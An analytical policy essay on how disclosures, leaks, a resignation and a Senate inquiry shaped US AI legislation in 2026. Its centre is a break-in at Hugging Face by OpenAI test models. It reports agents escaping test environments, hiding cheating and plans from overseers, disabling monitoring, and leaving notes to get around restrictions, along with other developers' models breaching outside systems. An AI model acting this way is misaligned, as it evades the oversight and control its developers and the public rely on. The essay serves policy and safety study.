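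Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted the government to the finding and that Anthropic disputed its seriousness. The Commerce Department had given no official explanation by then, so this account of the cause depends mainly on Anthropic, the company subject to the controls.

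Anthropic's own publications may have influenced officials beforehand. In April it had announced that it would give Mythos only to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse, so officials already had a warning from the developer that the model was dangerous. Nobody has shown that they relied on that warning.

Other causes are possible. Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon over the winter about military use of its models, and officials had labeled the company a national security risk. According to Duncan, officials had also considered export controls earlier, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic withdrew the access. Since the government had already considered export controls and was on bad terms with the company, it may have needed little prompting to act.

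A private warning can evidently move a government in days, while publication takes months or years to do so, but outsiders can't judge the resulting decision. On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the commerce secretary to ask what analysis his department had done and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Publishing Amazon's finding in full would have made the decision easier to check, but it might also have taught attackers how to get past the safeguards. Companies have good reason to keep some of the evidence that matters most to officials out of their system cards.

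### What OpenAI's statement added

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, in its notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack.

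The notice got some attention without OpenAI's help. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. A lawmaker who knew only what was public then would probably have blamed criminals and thought about cyber defence.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July shifted the concern from criminals to a leading developer losing control of its own models during a safety test. One of the models was a prototype that the public had never heard of. OpenAI (2026) said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened and to show what models could now do. The statement didn't ask for new rules, but lawmakers went on to use the facts in it. Two days later, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)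 named OpenAI's model and described it as having escaped its testing environment.

OpenAI may have had little choice about publishing, since by 21 July it was investigating together with Hugging Face, which could have named OpenAI itself. The statement may therefore have affected when the public found out, and from whom, more than whether it found out.

Specialists thought the statement gave too little detail. Three days after it appeared, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more information about the breach and about how companies use their models internally. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI published a fuller technical report in late August, but it had promised further details in its first statement, so the report can't be attributed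 entirely to the critics.

OpenAI's disclosure had its clearest effect on a competitor. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs and found breaches of outside organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Without it, Anthropic might not have known about its own incidents, let alone published them. Also on 30 July, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings and said that AI safety could not run "on the honor system".

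### Bills older than the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's notice. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

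The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but its text appears to predate the disclosure. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on the congressman's website, says the two men introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission. However, the copy of the bill that Lieu's office posted is stamped 13 July at 1:07 p.m., three days before Hugging Face told anyone outside about the breach and eight days before OpenAI did.

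The bill's wording also suggests that the drafters had something other than the breach in mind. Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", and the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were undergoing a structured test. A lawyer might argue that the exception stopped applying once the models had left the test environment, but someone writing a bill in response to the breach would hardly have left that question open. SB 53 had turned out to have a similar gap.

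The export controls are a better explanation for the bill. Lieu had signed the June letter about them, and in an opinion article he justified the bill by complaining that Washington had been forced to improvise with a trade law never designed for AI emergencies. His press release mentions both the controls and the breach. If the controls did start with Amazon's private warning, the kill switch bill originated in evidence that no company had published, and OpenAI's statement came in time to help promote it. By 6 August Lieu was saying that further hacks made passing the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

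The FRONTIER Act and two California bills were also older than the breach, while two other federal proposals came after it.

| Proposal | Earliest text | What happened after the breach | Law by 4 December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | By 13 July 2026 | Introduced 23 July | No |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 June 2026, within a larger draft | Introduced 23 July, later revised | No |
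| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | Signed 9 September | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026 | Discussion draft in December | No |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Announced in December | No |

The FRONTIER Act, by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. Most of these requirements were in the pair's June draft. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting the same month. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that lawmakers were already nervous about AI hacking before the breach, but that the breach spurred them to push for stricter rules.

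The older proposals fit Kingdon's account well. They already existed, and the breach gave their sponsors a reason to bring them forward. OpenAI's disclosure did not produce these bills, which predate it, but it may help them get a hearing by providing a vivid example.

The California laws are the only ones in the table that a legislature has enacted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes them as state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The breach may have made Newsom more willing to sign them, but both bills had been before the legislature for more than a year. In the same month he signed 13 bills on children's online safety and seven on data centers. So there was plenty of support for new technology laws in California, and most of it was unrelated to the dangers that developers describe in their safety documents.

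### From OpenAI's report to the Senate

Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, the country's most successful AI safety legislators, also reacted to the breach, asking AI companies for a voluntary agreement in an open letter on 4 September. KTVU reported that they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than government could act. The published incident had got their attention, but their choice of a voluntary agreement may also reflect timing, since California's legislature had finished its work for the year a few days earlier.

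On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal inquiry into the breach. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions, due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of internal documents. According to Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, Hawley wrote that he was opening the investigation in response to the findings in OpenAI's August report. He called it reckless that the company had not done more once its researchers knew the models had gone rogue.

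Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", so both the report's contents and its redactions gave him grounds for an inquiry. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. Some redactions may have been reasonable, because details of a successful attack can help other attackers, but readers of the public version can't tell those from any that spare the company embarrassment.

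OpenAI's report seems to explain the subject of Hawley's letter, but other news that week probably helps explain its timing. The letter also cites three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) adds that lawmakers appeared to be responding to an Anthropic researcher's resignation two days before the letter. On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. The two senators, who are from different parties, wrote nearly two weeks after OpenAI's report but within days of the resignation.

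His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, at which Altman declined to appear. Chris Painter testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test. Painter is the president of METR, one of the two outside groups that had studied the breach at OpenAI's invitation. Liu describes the breach as the hearing's main example of why the danger was no longer hypothetical. The weak point of the blackmail test a year before had been its fictional scenario, and Dunn's question about it got one answer and no follow-up. The breach led to an investigation, a demand for documents and its own hearing.

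The hearing also showed why attention may not lead to new rules. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that Beijing would tolerate rogue AI agents in a society it controls so tightly. A fuller incident report from OpenAI would not settle that argument, because it depends on what the Chinese government would do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to consider making developers strictly liable when their agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, and Hawley liked the principle that whoever breaks something should pay for it. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that companies may never report many of their incidents, so lawmakers don't know how common they are.

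### The White House accord

The day before the hearing, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An independent committee is to review the auditors' findings.

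Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves. It is not legally enforceable, although according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations. On the scale used here, the accord is not an enacted rule. It has since moved slightly closer to being one, because a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

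Earlier in September, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", so something changed his approach, if not his mind. Published incidents are one candidate. During the month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems, and OpenAI's had reached American and Australian government websites. But a good deal else happened in the same few weeks:

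- A researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention.
- Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.
- OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- The midterm campaign entered its last weeks, with data centers an issue in many races.

So many causes came so close together that nobody can tell how much each one contributed, and they also depend on one another. OpenAI paused its training after reports that its models had entered government websites, and those reports came from the company's own disclosures. If the companies had published nothing after July, the White House would have had less to respond to in September, though it might still have wanted an agreement with the industry before the election.

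### What Congress has enacted

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted a safety law for the most capable AI models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's June package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the package's safety rules, was with a different committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

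Congress's record made inaction likely. A bipartisan Senate group recommended AI safeguards in 2024, but little came of the recommendations. A bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly even though both parties support it.

The contents of the bills have changed, however. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals under consideration in December and find that none would override stricter state laws. All three would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

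The Hugging Face breach could plausibly have shaped the SAFE AI Act's provision on testing models before internal use. One of the models in the breach was an internal prototype, and the act, unlike the Kill Switch Act, was published afterward. Toner had also asked for more scrutiny of internal use three days after OpenAI's statement. But nobody has traced the provision to OpenAI's report, and state laws already called for companies to summarize the risks of internal use.

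The election explains the tougher bills at least as well as published AI findings do. Democrats won both chambers, and a member who expects to be in the majority has less reason to accept a freeze on state laws in exchange for a Republican's support. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act after the election, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. The campaign therefore produced binding rules, but on a subject that system cards don't cover.

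The breach has led to one change in how Congress is organised. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Moran and two Democrats. Lau and colleagues write that it will assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. At least a few members of Congress will therefore read future incident reports.

The December bills came less than five months after Hugging Face's notice, so it is too soon to conclude that no law will follow. If Congress moved as fast as it did on the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law around December 2027. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the spill fouled more than 1,000 miles of coastline, while the Hugging Face breach did limited damage to a single company, whose chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

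## Company documents compared with leaks, resignations and inquiries

Besides what a company chooses to publish, lawmakers and the public can learn from employees who leak information anonymously to reporters, insiders who speak out under their own names, and courts or legislative committees that open official inquiries and demand documents. The Hugging Face break-in came up in all three ways within ten weeks of OpenAI's first statement, so it offers a rare chance to compare these sources on the same event.

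### Four accounts of one break-in

OpenAI's statement of 21 July said whose models had done it, which was the most important question. Unnamed employees then gave reporters less flattering details. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Reuters learned that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on getting around the company's restrictions. Models had also reportedly shut down monitoring systems in previous tests. One employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes. Readers can't easily judge such claims without knowing who the employees are or what they left out.

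OpenAI also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research conduct an outside inquiry, though it was not an official one, since OpenAI set its terms. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR's 91-page report revealed how the agents coordinated and tried to keep their plans secret. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months of misbehaviour, but in less depth.

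The researchers had so many records to search that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called on companies the week after OpenAI's first statement to give outside investigators of such incidents broad access, including to training data.

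| Route | Credibility | Timing | Story | Control over framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own reports | It admitted a serious failure, but chose what to include | 21 July, with more in late August | A company finds a fault and repairs it | OpenAI |
| Leaks to reporters | Inside knowledge from people nobody can question | After OpenAI's first statement | Staff had seen warning signs | Reporters and their sources |
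| Jacob Coxon, a named insider | He gave up a job and shares, but produced no internal papers | 8 September | A researcher walks out over a danger to everyone | Coxon, until others replied |
| Senate inquiry | Senators can demand papers, but have political aims | From 10 September | Senators confront a powerful company | The subcommittee's chairman |

OpenAI gave the earliest of the four accounts and had the most control over its own. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who advocate halting the development of superintelligence, complained in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public learned only in August that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied. When one party publishes first, everyone else has to spend time correcting its version.

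### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

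By the next day the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). By then his former colleagues' comments were part of the story. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

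Coxon had some credibility. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he still held equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt the industry could have cost him money. But he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He witnessed what his colleagues believed and the pressure they worked under, but he did not accuse anyone of a specific act that could be investigated.

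Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, defended Coxon's sincerity but doubted the estimates. He thought the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing and that life inside the leading companies distorts people's forecasts (*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, 2026). If he is right, agreement among three Anthropic researchers is much weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who reflexively dismissed the warning as another industry attempt to scare people. Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found the account plausible and disconcerting.

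### Old news, new audience

Little of what Coxon wrote was new. In June, Anthropic had said that AI systems able to build their own successors "also might increase the risks of humans losing control". Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* set that statement beside his. In May, METR had used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a published report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A 2022 survey had found that the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* observes that these fears had never exactly been a secret.

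The 70 million views of a resignation can't properly be compared with the readership of a system card, because companies don't publish readership figures and nobody adds up the news stories that also spread a card's findings. The view count therefore doesn't show that resignations work and documents don't. Views are also a weak measure, because one person can produce several and may not have read any of the text. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) at one point reports more than 100 million views as more than 100 million accounts, which is a much larger claim.

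A fairer comparison is with other resignations announced on the same website. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had a nearly identical message and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in 48 hours. Coxon's had reached 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). The average of the three is about 59 million and the median is 6 million, so an employee considering a public resignation should expect an audience much closer to Leike's than to Coxon's. The sample is small and leaves out researchers who gave a warning when they left but got little attention.

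Since all three were insiders who quit over safety, that can't be why Coxon's post did so much better. Several other explanations are available:

- His colleagues confirmed what he said. paddo thinks this was decisive, although a post that is already spreading also attracts more replies.
- The public had become warier of the industry. Lichtenberg points to the turn against data centers in February and March, just as Sharma resigned.
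- AI had become visibly more capable and had broken into real companies. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had since dried out.
- Coxon had help. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive interview ready, and Lambert suspects that advocacy groups knew in advance.

The third explanation matters most here, because the public knew about the break-ins largely through the companies' own disclosures. Coxon cited the Hugging Face incident, and Marks cited models that had hacked their way out of tests. So the published reports may have caused some of the effect credited to the resignation. Nobody can say how much, because the explanations don't exclude one another and there was only one such week.

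The size of the audience also doesn't show that minds changed, and the polls taken that month were too small to distinguish a real rise in concern from chance. Politicians did react. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that he had already been drafting it. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling them what to do about it. Coxon did urge researchers at the companies to call for different conditions.

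Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had signed a letter on the same subject six weeks earlier, so the remark may not have been a concession. In his September essay, he called for slower progress, citing the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

### The staff letter

Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. It warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that research. They included senior figures such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. By September more than 1,300 people had signed.

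thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the signatories asked for preparation in case someone later needed to slow AI down, and took no position on slowing it now. This made the letter easier to sign, but it left out the most frightening part of what some signatories believed. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in his personal comment beneath the letter, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people had to slow it down to survive.

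Press coverage soon dropped the distinction. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) told CNN's readers that the staff had urged the government to slow development. A thousand insiders had agreed on the exact wording but could not control the headline. Anthropic had already had the same problem with its blackmail test.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the letter. Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but the break-in explains his statement at least as well as the letter does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in but doesn't mention it.

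### The tobacco papers

The best-known case of internal papers changing an industry began with a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, secretly copied documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In May 1994, about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. In a 1963 document, the company's lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Weeks before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

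Litigation then produced far more documents. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and by the time the parties settled in May 1998, the companies had handed over some 35 million pages. That November, 46 states reached a settlement that required the companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and put their documents online.

The papers probably changed few minds about whether smoking is dangerous, because most people already knew. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking caused lung cancer rose from 41% in 1954 to more than 90% by 1990. The papers showed that the companies had known too. The "truth" campaign, funded by the settlement, built advertisements for teenagers around the industry's deceptions. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and the economist Matthew Farrelly and his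 colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points. They compared places where teenagers had seen more of the advertisements with places where they had seen fewer. The estimate is for an expensive national campaign, so it is weak evidence of what the papers would have done if they had only been posted on a website.

The Food and Drug Administration used evidence from the papers when it claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress did so in 2009, fifteen years after the leak. The settlement came sooner, four years after the leak, but the papers were only one cause of it. Lawyers in Mississippi had begun planning the first state lawsuit, over the cost of treating sick smokers, before Glantz received the papers.

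### The Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left Facebook in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories on 13 September, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. Facebook's researchers had written on one internal slide about Instagram that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

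The company responded quickest, pausing its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first story. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of big technology companies fell from 56% in April 2021, five months before the disclosures, to 44% in the spring of 2022. Haugen is unlikely to have caused the fall, and support might have dropped further without her, but the papers clearly didn't produce a lasting surge in support.

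The EU and Britain were already working on online safety laws when Haugen testified to both parliaments in autumn 2021. The European Commission had proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published its draft online safety bill in May 2021. The EU adopted its law in October 2022, and Britain passed its own a year later. Haugen's evidence may have strengthened these laws, but it did not prompt them. In the United States, more than 40 states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over harm to young users in October 2023, two years after Haugen came forward. A children's online safety bill passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse.

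In both cases, then, the papers did more for people with a lawsuit or a bill already in progress than for public demand.

### Do shocking events create political will?

Some people who worry about AI think that even leaked papers won't be enough and that governments will act only after a frightening event, which they call a warning shot. Coxon thought incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could make agreements among American AI companies more realistic.

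Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, had attacked this hope more than a year earlier in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). She asks readers to imagine an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the company may dispute the finding anyway. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

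Probability theory gives a compact version of her argument. For someone who is unsure whether AI is dangerous,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the event if it isn't)

Suppose two people read the same news about July's break-in, and both initially put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One has thought about the subject and considers such a break-in five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, so she moves to 36%. The other has no idea what to expect in either case, so he puts the ratio at 1.2 and moves to 12%.

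A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes a related objection from Gwern, a writer on AI. Gwern argues that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who wants to can treat it as a bug that has been fixed. Something like this seems to have happened inside OpenAI, where staff had patched earlier escapes one at a time.

History partly supports Elmore. In the cases listed in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), the amount of harm is a poor guide to how governments responded. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did too little harm to measure, but the United States started no new nuclear plants for decades afterwards, although regulation was already tightening and companies were already cancelling orders. Covid killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but the rules on risky virus research did not change significantly. Scientists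 had predicted that certain chemicals would destroy ozone, and within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole, governments agreed to phase them out. But AI Impacts also lists mad cow disease, which had little to do with genetically modified crops and still preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to them, so people can be moved by an event they have misunderstood. The list consists mostly of events that had consequences, so it can't show how often a shock has none.

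The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both sides. Lawmakers who already had bills used it at once, as Elmore would expect. But it also impressed conservatives in the focus groups who had dismissed the executives' warnings, and nothing had prepared them for it except perhaps films like *Terminator*. The confusion Elmore predicted lasted only five days, because OpenAI said that the models were its own. An honest incident report can therefore help people recognize a warning shot quickly, though it can't supply the next step.

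Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning shot "before it's too late".

### Whether insiders need documents to be believed

Defenders of documentation respond to the point about Coxon's audience by arguing that people believe insiders and investigators because documents support them. This is largely right for the older cases. Former employees had criticised Facebook for years, but Haugen had the company's own research. Tobacco executives could dispute a scientist's findings much more easily than a memo from their own lawyer.

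Inquiries depend even more on records. METR's researchers could reconstruct what the agents had done only because OpenAI had kept logs and gave them access. Senator Hawley based his questions on the company's August report. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the break-in was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

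Coxon is the obvious counterexample, since he produced no papers and got more attention than any paper did. But he needed other people to vouch for him, and Marks pointed to incidents the companies had disclosed to show that the danger was real. An insider can evidently get attention without documents, but it is less clear that he can persuade a sceptic or give a lawyer usable evidence.

The tobacco memos and the Instagram slides were persuasive because the people who wrote them never expected the public to read them, whereas companies write system cards for publication. The need for evidence is therefore a better argument for keeping honest internal records, and for protecting employees who disclose them, than for publishing more.

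Published documents still help whistleblowers because they put the company's claims on record. Haugen's complaints to the SEC compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research. An employee in California with test results that contradicted a system card could do the same. State law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she could take the results to the attorney general as well as to a newspaper.

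## How publication can reassure, displace regulation or dry up

An insider can reveal only what the company recorded, and a company that expects its records to be published has a reason to record less. Publication can also weaken safeguards more directly, if officials stop looking for problems after reading a reassuring document or decide that a law is unnecessary because companies already report voluntarily.

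### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod's safety case had missed this danger.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, later a judge, led the official Nimrod inquiry. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to its original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the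 risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in British military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the procedure more than the argument. Above all, the writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He called this "paper safety" and thought it dangerous because it gave people a false sense of security. Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases a few years earlier, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

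Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when used properly. He recommended making them short and readable, and having the armed services and their regulator, rather than industry, write them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

Crash inquiries inevitably find safety cases that failed, and nobody has counted the accidents that other safety cases prevented. The Nimrod safety case also misled officials rather than the public, so it is more relevant to AI safety cases, which have similar readers, than to system cards. It is a poor argument for secrecy too, because the Nimrod had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and an engineer at its base who had read the safety case might have asked why nobody had dealt with the hot pipe.

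### Safety cases or risk reports

A later dispute about AI raised a similar issue to Haddon-Cave's proposed name. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies should publish all the significant evidence they have about catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff about their worries, and dangers nobody has enough evidence to rule out. These reports wouldn't have to state how large the risk is.

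Greenblatt's main worry about safety cases is that researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so. He expects that the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, which would put its staff under pressure to make the case look good. He admits that a company could also press the writers of a risk report to play down their concerns, but they would at least have set out to find the best arguments on both sides. Because experts disagree so much about AI risk, he also thinks they would find the evidence more useful than one company's argument.

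He also sets out the case against his own view. On this argument, developers should have to show that a model is safe before they go ahead, because the evidence will probably be sparse and developers can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. Suppose a company's tests for sabotage are inconclusive. A reader of its risk report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. The same tests would seem like a reason to stop if the company had been obliged to write a safety case, because it couldn't demonstrate safety.

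Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that the politics would work out that way. He expects developers to write bad safety cases, and he doesn't think pointing this out would move anyone to strong action. He would have developers admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. He might also have them include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

The consequences of a weak safety case depend largely on whether a regulator can block the release. If one can, the developer has a serious problem, and the burden of proof works as intended. An American developer currently needs nobody's approval to release a model, so a weak case brings it little more than criticism. Greenblatt therefore seems right about present conditions, but the opposing argument would become much stronger if Congress passed one of the bills that would let the government block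 dangerous models.

Events since Anthropic published its pilot risk report in October 2025 mildly support his view. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause near danger thresholds, which were the closest they had come to accepting a burden of proof. OpenAI did pause training in September 2026, but after its models had got into government websites, not because anyone had found a flaw in a safety argument. The pause is weak evidence, since it involved one company in an unusually tense month.

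The pilot report also shows how narrow a reassuring conclusion can be. In it, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low. Nine months later, it disclosed that Claude models had breached real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The report wasn't necessarily wrong, because sabotage and a misconfigured test are different dangers, but the disclosure would have surprised a reader who remembered only the words "very low".

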